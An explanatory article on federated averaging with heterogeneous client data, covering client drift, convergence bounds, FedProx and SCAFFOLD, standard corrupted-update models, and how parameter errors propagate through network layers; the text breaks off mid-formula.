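# Federated learning on differing client data: why training is fragile, and how model architecture affects sensitivity to corrupted updates

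## Federated averaging, differing client data and corrupted updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones or institutions such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the copy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a server. The server combines them into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile devices in mind, since the photos and typed text on a phone are useful for training but private.

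*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. Cross-device training involves up to ten billion phones or sensors, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part at a time. Cross-silo training involves about 2 to 100 organisations. In both, the server never sees the raw data, so it cannot check whether a client's data resemble other clients' data or whether the client trained properly.

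### One round of FedAvg

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds, and each round has five steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction C of the K clients, which gives n = C·K participants (at least one).
2. It sends all of them the current shared parameters θ.
3. Each participant k trains on its own sₖ examples. It takes a batch of B examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's loss on the batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a small step the other way, and goes on to the next batch. After E passes over its data it has taken E·sₖ/B local steps.
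4. It sends its new parameters θₖ to the server.
5. The server replaces θ by the weighted average

θ_new = Σₖ (sₖ/S) · θₖ

where S is the number of examples held by the participants together. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, take S over that round's participants only, so that the weights add up to one. A client may also send the difference Δₖ = θₖ − θ. The server then adds the weighted average of the differences to θ and arrives at the same model, so the word "update" covers both forms.

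McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, among 100 clients with 600 images each. With C = 0.1, E = 5 and B = 10, ten clients take part in each round, each client takes 300 local steps, and each client's model has a weight of one tenth in the average.

If every client treats its whole dataset as one batch and takes a single gradient step from the shared parameters θ, the averaged model is exactly what one gradient step on their pooled data would produce. With more local steps this no longer holds, because from the second step on each client computes its gradient at its own parameters instead of the shared ones. Clients take more local steps anyway because sending models is slow compared with computing locally. In the 2016 experiments, a small network trained on shuffled MNIST data needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one local step per round and 20 rounds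 with 300 steps, a reduction by a factor of about thirty. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same change reduced the count from 483 rounds to 229, a factor of about two.

### How client data differ

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each client's loss then equals the overall loss in expectation. With non-IID data, the clients' distributions differ, and McMahan and colleagues note that a client's loss may be "an arbitrarily bad approximation" to the overall loss. The clients' models then move towards different optima during local training, which is called client drift.

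Data can be non-IID in several ways. Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for its label.

In label skew, the distribution of labels, P(y), differs between clients. McMahan and colleagues created it artificially in the two-digit division of MNIST by sorting the images by digit, cutting them into 200 blocks of 300, and giving each client two blocks. Label skew can also arise naturally, for example when a hospital specialises in a few diseases.

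In feature shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between clients, while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, two people may write the same digit with a different slant and stroke width. In medicine, the difference often comes from the equipment. *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) uses Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals with different scanners.

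Clients can also hold very different amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues made each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays a client, which gave them 1,146 clients, many with only a few lines and a few with a great many. Clients with more examples have more influence in FedAvg, both because their weight in the average is larger and because, for the same E and B, they take more local steps before averaging.

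Avent and colleagues list two further ways client data can differ. Clients may have different inputs for the same label; for example, parked cars have snow on them in winter only in some places. Clients may also give the same input different labels, as when two people judge the sentiment of a sentence differently. When labels differ in this way, no single model can be right for everyone, however well it is trained.

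How much harm each kind of difference does is not fully settled. In 2021 Li, Diao and colleagues compared them on nine datasets and found that label skew with one class per client was the hardest case, while feature shift and unequal sizes had little influence on FedAvg's accuracy. Their handwriting test was mild, though, because they assigned writers at random to the clients, ten by default. Each client therefore held samples from many writers, which must have evened out much of the difference. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the same kind of data with one writer per client. In that setting, it lists distinct handwriting and unequal amounts of data among the factors that destabilise training.

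### The Dirichlet split

Real federated datasets are hard to obtain, so most experiments split a public dataset among clients. Experimenters usually create label skew with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. In the version Li, Diao and colleagues describe, the experimenter draws one list for each class, with one share per client, and gives each client its share of that class's examples.

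The concentration parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. With N clients, each share has mean 1/N and variance (N − 1)/(N²(Nα + 1)). For ten clients, the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points at α = 5, 12 points at α = 0.5 and 24 points at α = 0.05. Since shares cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation of 24 points means that most shares are close to zero and one or two are very large. In the partitions plotted in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), clients at α = 0.05 have only two or three classes, while clients at α = 5 have a fairly balanced mix. At α = 1, every possible list of shares is equally likely, including very uneven ones.

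A second version draws a list of class shares for each client. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to give 100 clients 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As α approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as α grows, all clients approach the same mix. They found that accuracy fell and training became more volatile at low α. Unlike the per-class version, this one keeps the clients' datasets equal in size.

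The two also use α on different scales. Hsu and colleagues divide their α among the ten classes, so their 0.5 amounts to 0.05 per class, and results quoted "at α = 0.5" from two papers may describe very different degrees of skew. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still uses the method, setting α to 0.5 for its non-IID medical experiments. A Dirichlet split of this kind imitates only label skew, not differences between scanners.

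### Corrupted updates

A corrupted update is one that does not result from correct local training on correct data. For example, a hospital's update is corrupted if its software scrambled the labels, but not if the labels are right and the patients are unusual, however far the update lies from the others. The server receives only the numbers in the update, so it is easy to confuse differing data with corruption.

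Many corruptions are accidents. Avent and colleagues describe bugs in the data pipeline, the software that turns raw records into training examples. It may invert the pixels of every image, for instance, and the server has no direct way of noticing. Local training may fail outright, or the network may distort an update on its way to the server. (A client that drops out and sends nothing is a different problem, since FedAvg simply averages whatever arrives.)

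Other corruptions are deliberate. An attacker may change the training data but train normally, as in the label flipping studied in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025). With ten classes, this turns every 0 into a 9, every 1 into an 8, and so on. An attacker may also alter the update directly. Robustness theory usually assumes the worst case, a Byzantine client, which can send any update. Avent and colleagues expect accidents to be less damaging than attacks but possibly more common, and a defence that works against Byzantine clients also works against accidents.

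Experiments need corruptions that others can reproduce. Three are standard, and Konstantin and colleagues use all of them. Let θₖ be the parameters that client k has correctly trained and θ̃ₖ the parameters it sends.

**Gaussian noise.** The client adds an independent random number to every parameter:

θ̃ₖ = θₖ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

For d parameters, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. Its effect depends on the size of the parameters. Noise with σ = 0.01 hardly matters where parameters are typically near 1, but it is about ten times as large as parameters near 0.001. The useful measure is therefore the relative perturbation, the size of the change divided by the size of the parameters.

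**Sign reversal.** The client multiplies by a negative constant:

θ̃ₖ = −α·θₖ, with α > 0

(This α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.) Papers differ on what they reverse. Konstantin and colleagues speak of reversing the direction of optimisation, but their formula negates the trained parameters, as does the attack in *FedSV* (2025). *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) flips the sign of the local model update. If "update" there means the difference Δₖ, this attack is much smaller. Take α = 1 and suppose local training has changed the parameters by 1%. Reversing the parameters then makes an error of −2θₖ, a relative perturbation of 200%, while reversing the difference makes an error of −2Δₖ, or about 2%. Each attack leaves the length of the vector it reverses unchanged, so a server that only checks whether that vector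 is unusually long will miss it.

**Random weights.** The client sends freshly initialised parameters, as if training had never happened:

θ̃ₖ = θ_random

A client that sends random weights imitates a technical failure. This would be expected to cause trouble because FedAvg relies on clients starting from the same parameters, and random weights don't come from that shared start. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters produced a bad model, while averaging two that had started from the same parameters produced a model better than either.

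### What the average does with an error

A plain average offers no protection against any of this. Let n clients have equal weight, and let one of them send its correct parameters plus an error e. The server computes

(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ + e)/n = θ̄ + e/n

where θ̄ is the average it should have obtained. The error enters divided by n, and this is so whatever its size. An error a thousand times larger moves the shared model a thousand times further. A client that wants to shift the model by some amount v need only send an error of n·v.

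Suppose that ten clients agree exactly on θ, but one reverses the sign and sends −θ. The average is (9θ − θ)/10 = 0.8θ, so every parameter shrinks by a fifth. If the same client sends −9θ, every parameter becomes zero. With unequal datasets, the factor 1/n becomes the client's weight sₖ/S, so a faulty hospital that holds half the data passes on half its error. Dilution therefore protects against a small fault among thousands of phones, but gives very little protection among five hospitals.

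The combined effect of several corrupted clients depends on whether their errors are the same or independent. If f of n clients send the same error e, the average moves by f·e/n. If they add independent noise, part of it cancels, and the typical shift grows only with √f. This is consistent with simulations by Li, Cheng and colleagues, in which sign reversal hurt a simple classifier more than random noise did when the corrupted clients had the same share of the total weight. They also state a theorem that, in linear regression, the expected shift in the parameters is proportional to that share. The expected shift is zero for noise with mean zero, so the theorem doesn't measure the harm caused by the noise's spread. Robust aggregation rules, which replace the mean with something like a median, are designed to limit the influence of a few clients.

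### The parts of a network

The arithmetic above covers only changes to the parameters. How much a given change affects the predictions users see depends on the network.

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes numbers (activations) from those of the previous layer. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position, so a few parameters serve the whole image. Depth is the number of successive layers that have parameters. Width is the number of units in a layer, or the number of filters if the layer is convolutional. The convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained on MNIST is shallow. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units and an output layer, with 1,663,370 parameters in all.

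Deep networks usually also need skip connections and normalisation layers. A skip connection carries a layer's input past that layer and joins it to a later layer's input or output, which gives information a shorter path through the network. DenseNet121, a network with 121 layers, has skip connections throughout. A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard mean and variance. The most common kind, batch normalisation, does this using the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and stored averages when the model is in use.

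### Two questions

Konstantin and colleagues write the error of a corrupted model on a client's data as a sum of two terms, though strictly the sum is an upper bound because the two can partly cancel. The first term is the error the uncorrupted model would make on that data, and the second is E|h(θ; x) − h(θ̃; x)|, the average change in the prediction h when the corrupted parameters replace the correct ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Don't Reach for the Stars*, Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay (2025) wrote the second term as the level of corruption times the model's sensitivity to it. This is a simplification, since doubling the corruption need not double the change in prediction, but it isolates sensitivity as the factor that architecture would affect.

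Client heterogeneity can destabilise training even when every client is honest. How much it does so is a separate question from how much a network's architecture changes the damage done by a given error. Answering the question about architecture requires putting errors of the same relative size into different networks.

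## How local training on differing data pulls models apart

Client drift arises when clients' data differ and clients take more than one local step per round, even if no client is faulty. The drift can be calculated exactly for a model with a single parameter.

### Two clients and one parameter

Let client i have the loss

fᵢ(x) = (aᵢ/2)(x − cᵢ)²

Its optimum is cᵢ, and the curvature aᵢ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. Client 1 has a₁ = 1 and c₁ = 0, and client 2 has a₂ = 4 and c₂ = 1. The overall loss is the average of the two, and its gradient is zero at

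x* = Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ = 4/5 = 0.8

The true optimum lies nearer to client 2's because moving away from there costs more.

With learning rate η, one local step takes x to x − ηaᵢ(x − cᵢ), which multiplies the distance from cᵢ by 1 − ηaᵢ. For η = 0.1 that factor is 0.9 for client 1 and 0.6 for client 2. After H local steps, client i has therefore covered the share

wᵢ = 1 − (1 − ηaᵢ)^H

of the way from the shared model to its own optimum. The server's averaging then moves x by the mean of wᵢ(cᵢ − x). The shared model comes to rest where this mean is zero, at the fixed point

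x̂ = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

FedAvg thus weights the clients by wᵢ instead of aᵢ, the weights that give the true optimum. With one local step, wᵢ = ηaᵢ, so the learning rate cancels and x̂ = 0.8. With ten steps, w₁ is about 0.651 and w₂ about 0.994. Client 2 nearly reaches its optimum in a few steps and then hardly moves, while client 1 keeps moving and gains more influence than it should have.

| Local steps per round | Fixed point of FedAvg | Overall loss there |
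|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 0.532 | 0.290 |
| ever more | 0.500 | 0.313 |

More rounds don't fix this. If training starts exactly at 0.8 with ten local steps, client 1 returns 0.279 and client 2 returns 0.999. The average is 0.639, and after a few more rounds the model settles at 0.604. A smaller learning rate helps, but it slows training. At η = 0.01, the fixed point for ten steps is 0.778, but each round removes only about 22% of the remaining distance to the fixed point, compared with 82% at η = 0.1.

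If both clients have the same curvature, the shares wᵢ are equal for any number of local steps and cancel from the formula, so x̂ is the plain average of the two optima, which is also the true optimum. This holds however far apart the optima are. With curvature 1 and optima at 0 and 1,000, the model settles at 500 whether the clients take one local step per round or ten. The clients still drift, and after ten steps from 500 they are at about 174 and 826, but their errors are equal and opposite, so averaging cancels them. In this example, the model is biased only if the clients' optima and curvatures both differ.

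### Gradient dissimilarity and the convergence of FedAvg

Nobody can write down the fixed point for a network with millions of parameters, so convergence theory works with a bound on how much the clients' gradients differ. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, assume constants G ≥ 0 and B ≥ 1 such that, for every θ,

(1/K) Σₖ ‖∇fₖ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(θ)‖²

Here fₖ is the loss of client k, f is the average loss over all K clients, and B is a constant, not the batch size. Identical clients have G = 0 and B = 1. At the true optimum the overall gradient is zero, so G must be at least the typical size of the clients' gradients there. In the worked example these gradients are 0.8 and −0.8, so G is at least 0.8.

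Their theorem on FedAvg makes three further assumptions. Each client's loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters. Batch gradients are correct on average, with variance at most σ². The server picks the n participants of each round uniformly at random. If the losses also curve upwards by at least μ in every direction (strong convexity), FedAvg with well-chosen step sizes reaches an error of ε after a number of rounds of the order of

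σ²/(μHnε) + (1 − n/K)·G²/(μnε) + √β·G/(μ√ε) + B²β/μ

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the noise of small batches, and more local steps reduce it. The second comes from sampling clients and vanishes when all take part. The third is the cost of client drift. It remains with exact gradients and full participation, and it grows tenfold when the target error shrinks a hundredfold. Gradient descent with one exact step per round has no such term. A similar bound holds for non-convex losses, the kind that neural networks have.

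The theorem is consistent with the worked example, where FedAvg uses a fixed learning rate and never reaches the optimum. The theorem allows a smaller learning rate for each smaller ε, and smaller steps take more rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that better analysis cannot remove the third term. For any positive G and μ, there are strongly convex losses on which FedAvg with two or more local steps has an error of at least order G²/(μR²) after R rounds. This is a worst-case result, so a large G does not always lead to such an error. For example, the two clients with optima at 0 and 1,000 have a G of at least 500 but no bias.

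Their experiments on a simple model, published in 2020, fit the theory. They trained a linear classifier on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. With the data sorted by label, FedAvg needed 258 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with 5 local steps, 711 with 50, and more than 1,000 with 100. Distributed gradient descent with one step per round needed 317. When a tenth of each client's data came from a random mix, extra local steps reduced the number of rounds FedAvg needed, from 74 with 5 steps to 18 with 100.

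### Weight divergence

*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) provides an early measurement of drift in neural networks. The researchers divided MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of ten spoken keywords evenly among ten clients. Depending on the experiment, each client held a random mix of classes, two classes or only one. They trained small convolutional networks with FedAvg and compared them with networks trained centrally on the pooled data, using batches ten times as large to match the ten clients. With random mixes, FedAvg came close to central training. With skewed labels and one pass over the local data per round, it lost the following percentage points of accuracy.

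| Classes per client | Batch size | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | small | 1.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| Two | large | 2.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| One | small | 11.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 |
| One | large | 6.5 | 37.7 | 43.6 |

Even a CIFAR-10 network that had first been trained centrally became less accurate when training continued with FedAvg on the skewed data.

They explained the losses by weight divergence, which they defined as

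‖θ_FedAvg − θ_central‖ / ‖θ_central‖

for two models that start from the same parameters. This is a relative perturbation, with the centrally trained model as the reference. They proved an upper bound on the distance in the numerator. After each round it is at most an amplified copy of the distance before the round, plus a term that grows with Σ|pₖ(y) − p(y)|, the gap between a client's class shares and the overall shares, summed over the classes. With ten equally common classes, this gap runs from 0 for a perfect mix to 1.8 for a single class.

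In this design, nearly all the loss in accuracy came from extreme label skew. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.0% at a gap of 0 and still 78.2% at 1.08, then dropped to 54.4% at 1.764 and 44.0% at 1.8. The gap measures only differences in labels, so it is zero for two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners.

Divergence and accuracy loss both rise with skew, but this does not prove that divergence explains the accuracy loss. Two models with very different parameters can make similar predictions, and a small change to sensitive parameters can ruin a model's predictions.

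### When the participants change every round

When the clients have equal curvatures, their errors cancel because both clients take part in each round. Suppose instead that the server picks only one client per round. With curvature 1, optima at 0 and 1, and a shared model already at the true optimum of 0.5, ten local steps move the model to 0.174 or 0.826, depending on which client is picked. Even a single local step moves it to 0.45 or 0.55. The model therefore jumps back and forth between rounds even though the curvatures are equal.

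Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) call this period drift in *FedEve* and define it as the expected squared distance between the average gradient of a round's participants and the average gradient of all clients. In a simple calculation, they find that the squared gap between the participants' class mix and the overall mix is proportional to client heterogeneity divided by the number of participants, so quadrupling the participants would reduce it to a quarter. The second term in the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, which has the factor (1 − n/K)/n, describes the same effect.

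To separate the two kinds of drift, Shen and colleagues ran FedAvg with client drift alone, period drift alone, and both together, and also on IID data. At a Dirichlet α of 0.01, which is extreme label skew, client drift alone gave results close to the IID run. Period drift alone made training unstable, and both together gave the worst results. This suggests that client sampling causes some of the instability that others attribute to local training. The result applies to cross-device training, where a few sampled clients represent thousands. There is no period drift when, for example, the clients are five hospitals that all take part in every round.

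Their remedy, FedEve, has the server predict the next update from past updates and blend the prediction with the average of the clients' actual updates, giving more weight to whichever has the lower estimated variance. At α = 0.01, it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, so most of the loss from skewed data remained.

### Which layers drift most

Zhao and colleagues also computed weight divergence for each layer after a single round. Divergence rose with label skew in every layer, most sharply in the first convolutional layer and in the last layer, the classifier that turns features into class scores.

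In *Learning From Drift*, Kim and Shin (2023) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, split among ten clients, and penalised local models for moving away from the shared model in one part of the network at a time. During local training, they tracked how similar the two models' class scores stayed and how far their predicted probabilities diverged. Penalising changes in the classifier's outputs limited the divergence best and raised accuracy from 69.1% to 70.8%. Penalising changes in the earlier layers' features gave 68.9%. Penalties on the parameters made little difference in any part of the network, with accuracy between 68.6% and 69.7%.

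The classifier stands out in both experiments, and label skew can explain why. A client without cat images lowers the score for "cat" on every example it trains on, and nothing in its data raises it again. But Kim and Shin measured which restraint helps, and that is only indirect evidence of where drift is largest. They also compared outputs, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared parameters, which may be why the first convolutional layer stands out only in the earlier work.

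If drift mainly disrupts the classifier, the features below it may survive averaging. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) tests this. The main experiment trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with ten clients and 100 rounds. Accuracy was 68.3% with IID data and 43.1% at a Dirichlet α of 0.05, where the model recognised no cats or deer. The researchers then froze everything below the classifier and trained a new linear classifier on the features, using the full training set, which reached 64.7% accuracy. Retraining the existing classifier on only 200 images, 20 per class, raised accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%.

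In these experiments, the clients had removed 99.9% of their weights during training to make the networks easier to analyse. A control without this step gave similar results. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49.9%, and training a new classifier on the frozen features raised it to 65.8%. By this measure, about a third of the drop came from worse features and two thirds from a classifier that no longer fitted them.

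The researchers also searched for small subnetworks that each recognise one class, and found one with a nearly perfect score for every class, including cats. This evidence is weaker because the score counts only images of the class in question, so a subnetwork that labelled every image "cat" would also score 100% for cats. The new linear classifier is a better test because it must distinguish all ten classes. Its success means that a large parameter distance does not necessarily mean that averaging has erased what the clients learned. These results concern label skew, and a difference in scanners might affect the early layers more.

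### The case that differing data can be harmless

Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, note that theory predicts FedAvg should suffer badly when clients' gradients differ. Yet it works very well on many realistic federated datasets, where methods built to correct drift do hardly better. They argue that gradient dissimilarity is the wrong measure because it averages the sizes of the clients' deviations, so deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. Only the average of the deviations themselves affects the shared model, and that average can be close to zero even when each deviation is large.

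Their alternative starts every client at the true optimum θ* and lets it take H local steps to θₖ. The average drift at optimum is

ρ = ‖ average over k of (θ* − θₖ)/(ηH) ‖

In the worked example with curvatures 1 and 4, ten local steps from 0.8 give terms of 0.521 and −0.199, so ρ is 0.161. With equal curvatures of 1 and optima at 0 and 1,000, the terms are about 326 and −326, and ρ is exactly zero. Gradient dissimilarity G is larger in the second case, at least 500 compared with at least 0.8 in the first, although only the first has a bias.

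The same holds in many dimensions. For quadratic losses, each client's drift from θ* is its gradient there multiplied by a matrix that depends only on its curvature, the learning rate and H. If all clients have the same curvature, they share the same matrix, so their average drift is that matrix times their average gradient at θ*, which is zero by definition. Karimireddy and colleagues had reached a related conclusion for their method, SCAFFOLD. On quadratic losses, differences in curvature limit the benefit of its local steps, but the distance between the optima does not.

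Equal curvature is a special case, so Wang and colleagues construct another example. All clients follow the same linear rule from input to label, with random noise, but have different inputs, as in the feature shift described in the previous section. Each client's optimum differs from that rule by an amount that depends on its own noise, and gradient dissimilarity can be arbitrarily large. But the errors are independent, so ρ tends to zero as the number of clients grows. They also prove that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, client heterogeneity affects the final error of FedAvg only through a term proportional to ρ². When ρ is zero, differing data do not slow convergence, and extra local steps can make FedAvg faster than one-step gradient descent.

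To see whether ρ is small in practice, Wang and colleagues estimated it on FEMNIST, a version of EMNIST divided by writer, and on next-word prediction for Stack Overflow posts. They first trained a model without local steps to approximate θ*, then let the clients train from there. As the number of local steps grew, the individual drifts became larger on average, but the average drift stayed near zero. During an ordinary FedAvg run on FEMNIST, the bound based on the sizes of individual drifts was about ten times too large at rounds 50 and 100. An experiment in the SCAFFOLD paper is consistent with this. With a two-layer network on EMNIST sorted by label, FedAvg reached 78.7% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, compared with 76.6% for one-step gradient descent.

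Wang and colleagues' argument has limits. The proofs assume strongly convex losses, which deep networks don't have. Wang and colleagues accept that more heterogeneity worsens convergence on artificially extreme splits, and they suggest separate models for separate clients where ρ is very large. Cancellation also requires many clients with independent errors, as in FEMNIST, so a group of five hospitals would not meet the condition.

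Federated training can also fail when every client's data follows the same rule from input to output. In *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange*, Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train networks to predict solutions of physical equations, using clients whose inputs do not overlap at all, and report that FedAvg fails in this setting. A flexible network can fit one region of inputs and be arbitrary elsewhere, more so than a linear model can. The paper describes the effect of heterogeneity on FedAvg as "not fully settled".

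The two positions are mathematically compatible, since one concerns the worst case and the other concerns cases where errors cancel. The cancellation is of little help to a server that screens for corrupted updates, because at θ* the honest clients at 174 and 826 average to the right answer but each looks badly wrong on its own.

### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx adds a penalty (m/2)‖θₖ − θ‖² to each client's loss for moving away from the shared parameters θ, where m sets the strength. In the worked example with unlimited local steps, client i then moves only a fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + m) of the way towards its own minimum, instead of all the way. The fixed point moves from 0.5 to 0.615 at m = 1 and to 0.759 at m = 10, so the bias shrinks but doesn't disappear. Progress also slows, with each round covering 65% of the distance to the fixed point at m = 1 but only 19% at m = 10.

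SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step instead. Client k stores an estimate vₖ of its own gradient, the server stores the average v of these estimates, and the client steps along

∇fₖ(θₖ) − vₖ + v

The correction replaces the client-specific part of the gradient with the direction common to all clients. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as one that makes every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum. In the worked example, the gradients at 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero. If the stored estimates have these values, neither client moves away from 0.8, however many local steps it takes. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges without any bound on gradient dissimilarity. The method requires every client to keep vₖ between rounds and send the change in vₖ along with the model update.

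In their 2020 comparison, SCAFFOLD needed the fewest rounds whenever the clients' data differed, and FedProx, with m fixed at 1, was slower than FedAvg. Later results are much less favourable to SCAFFOLD. Shen and colleagues tested all three methods with ten participants per round and one pass over the local data, and obtained these accuracies (in per cent):

| Data and split | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
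|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, by writer | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| FEMNIST, α = 0.1 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 79.8 |
| FEMNIST, α = 0.01 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 1 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.01 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 1.0 |

An accuracy of 1.0% on 100 classes is no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for SCAFFOLD's collapse. When a client rarely takes part, its stored estimate is many rounds old. And a client with much more data than the others takes more local steps and applies the same correction at each, which can move the model too far. Neither problem necessarily arises among a few institutions of similar size that take part in every round, so the table is weak evidence of how SCAFFOLD would perform in that setting.

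FedProx stays within about one point of FedAvg in all six rows. Kim and Shin found similar results on four datasets, where FedProx scored from 0.9 points below FedAvg to 1.3 points above it.

With five local passes per round, the methods ranked differently on FEMNIST. On the split by writer, FedAvg averaged 66.4% with a standard deviation of 30.6 points. Those figures would result if four runs in five ended near 82% and one collapsed to 5.1%, the accuracy at which other failed runs finished. FedProx averaged 51.1% with a standard deviation of 37.5 points, which would fit two collapses in five runs. SCAFFOLD averaged 80.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Long local training with few participants can therefore occasionally make a FedAvg run fail, even on a dataset where Wang and colleagues found almost no average drift at the optimum.

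Neither method is designed to reject a corrupted update. The FedProx penalty acts during the client's own training, so it restrains only clients that train correctly, and the server still averages every update it receives. SCAFFOLD also averages every update, and a fault can spread through v as well. If a client once reports a change to its vₖ that is wrong by e, the server's v is off by e/K, and every honest client adds that error to each of its local steps. Later correct reports do not remove the error, because clients send only changes to vₖ and the server keeps a running total.

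## How a parameter error travels through a shallow and a deep network

Averaging a corrupted update into the shared model leaves slightly wrong parameters in every layer. How wrong the model's predictions become depends on how the layers propagate those errors, which depends on the number of layers and how they connect.

### One layer at a time

Take a network without skip connections. Layer i multiplies the activations it receives by a weight matrix Wᵢ and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that the weights are off by Uᵢ, and that errors in earlier layers have changed the layer's input from h to h̃. Before the ReLU, the layer's output is off by

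(Wᵢ + Uᵢ)h̃ − Wᵢh = (Wᵢ + Uᵢ)(h̃ − h) + Uᵢh

The layer transforms the error it receives, h̃ − h, and adds an error of its own, Uᵢh. ReLU can shrink the combined error but can't enlarge it, because it never moves two vectors further apart.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, applied this step to each layer in turn and obtained a bound for the whole network. Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Let f(x) be the class scores for an input x of length at most B, and f̃(x) the scores after the perturbation. If the network has d layers and ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d in each of them, then

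‖f̃(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2.72 · B · (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖

The constant is Euler's number, rounded up. B times the product of the norms is the greatest possible length of the output, and the sum adds up the layers' relative perturbations. When every layer has the same relative perturbation, the bound grows in proportion to depth if every norm is 1, and each extra layer also doubles it if every norm is 2.

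This is a loose worst case, which assumes that each layer stretches both the signal and the error as much as it can, and that errors from different layers never cancel. For a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the spectral norm is about twice the factor by which the matrix stretches a typical vector. The product of the norms therefore overstates typical growth about a thousandfold over ten such layers, and by a factor of about 10³⁶ over 121 layers. Trained matrices are not random, but their inputs also don't all point in the direction the matrix stretches most. The condition on Uᵢ is also strict for deep networks, allowing a relative perturbation of only 0.83% per layer at 121 layers.

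### A chain of layers

A simpler model gives a better idea of typical growth. In it, each layer is a single number, so the network multiplies its input by w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_L. An error turns each wᵢ into wᵢ(1 + eᵢ), which multiplies the output by the product of all the factors (1 + eᵢ).

If the errors are aligned, meaning that every eᵢ equals the same e, the relative change in the output is

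(1 + e)^L − 1

If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation e, the product has a mean of 1 and a mean square of (1 + e²)^L. The typical relative change is then

√((1 + e²)^L − 1)

which is roughly e√L as long as the result is small.

| Relative error per layer | Layers | Change if aligned | Change if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 16 | 27% | 6.0% |
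| 1.5% | 121 | 506% | 17% |
| 0.3% | 121 | 44% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 2 | 32% | 21% |

With an error of 1.5% per layer, the change in the 121-layer chain is about 170 times that in the two-layer chain if the errors are aligned, but only 8 times if they are independent. Two layers with independent errors of 15% produce a larger change than 121 layers with independent errors of 1.5%. Comparing a shallow and a deep network therefore means little unless we know the relative size of the error in each and have some idea of whether the errors are aligned.

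A faulty client that reverses signs causes aligned errors across layers, whereas the errors from Gaussian noise are independent. In the earlier example, one reversed client in ten caused a 20% shrinkage. Repeated at every layer, that would cut the output of a two-layer chain to 64% of its correct value, and that of a 121-layer chain to about two trillionths.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, prove a version of the aligned formula for networks with full weight matrices. Let eₖ be the relative perturbation of layer k. The relative change in the output is at most

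(βκ²/α)^L · [(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…(1 + e_L) − 1]

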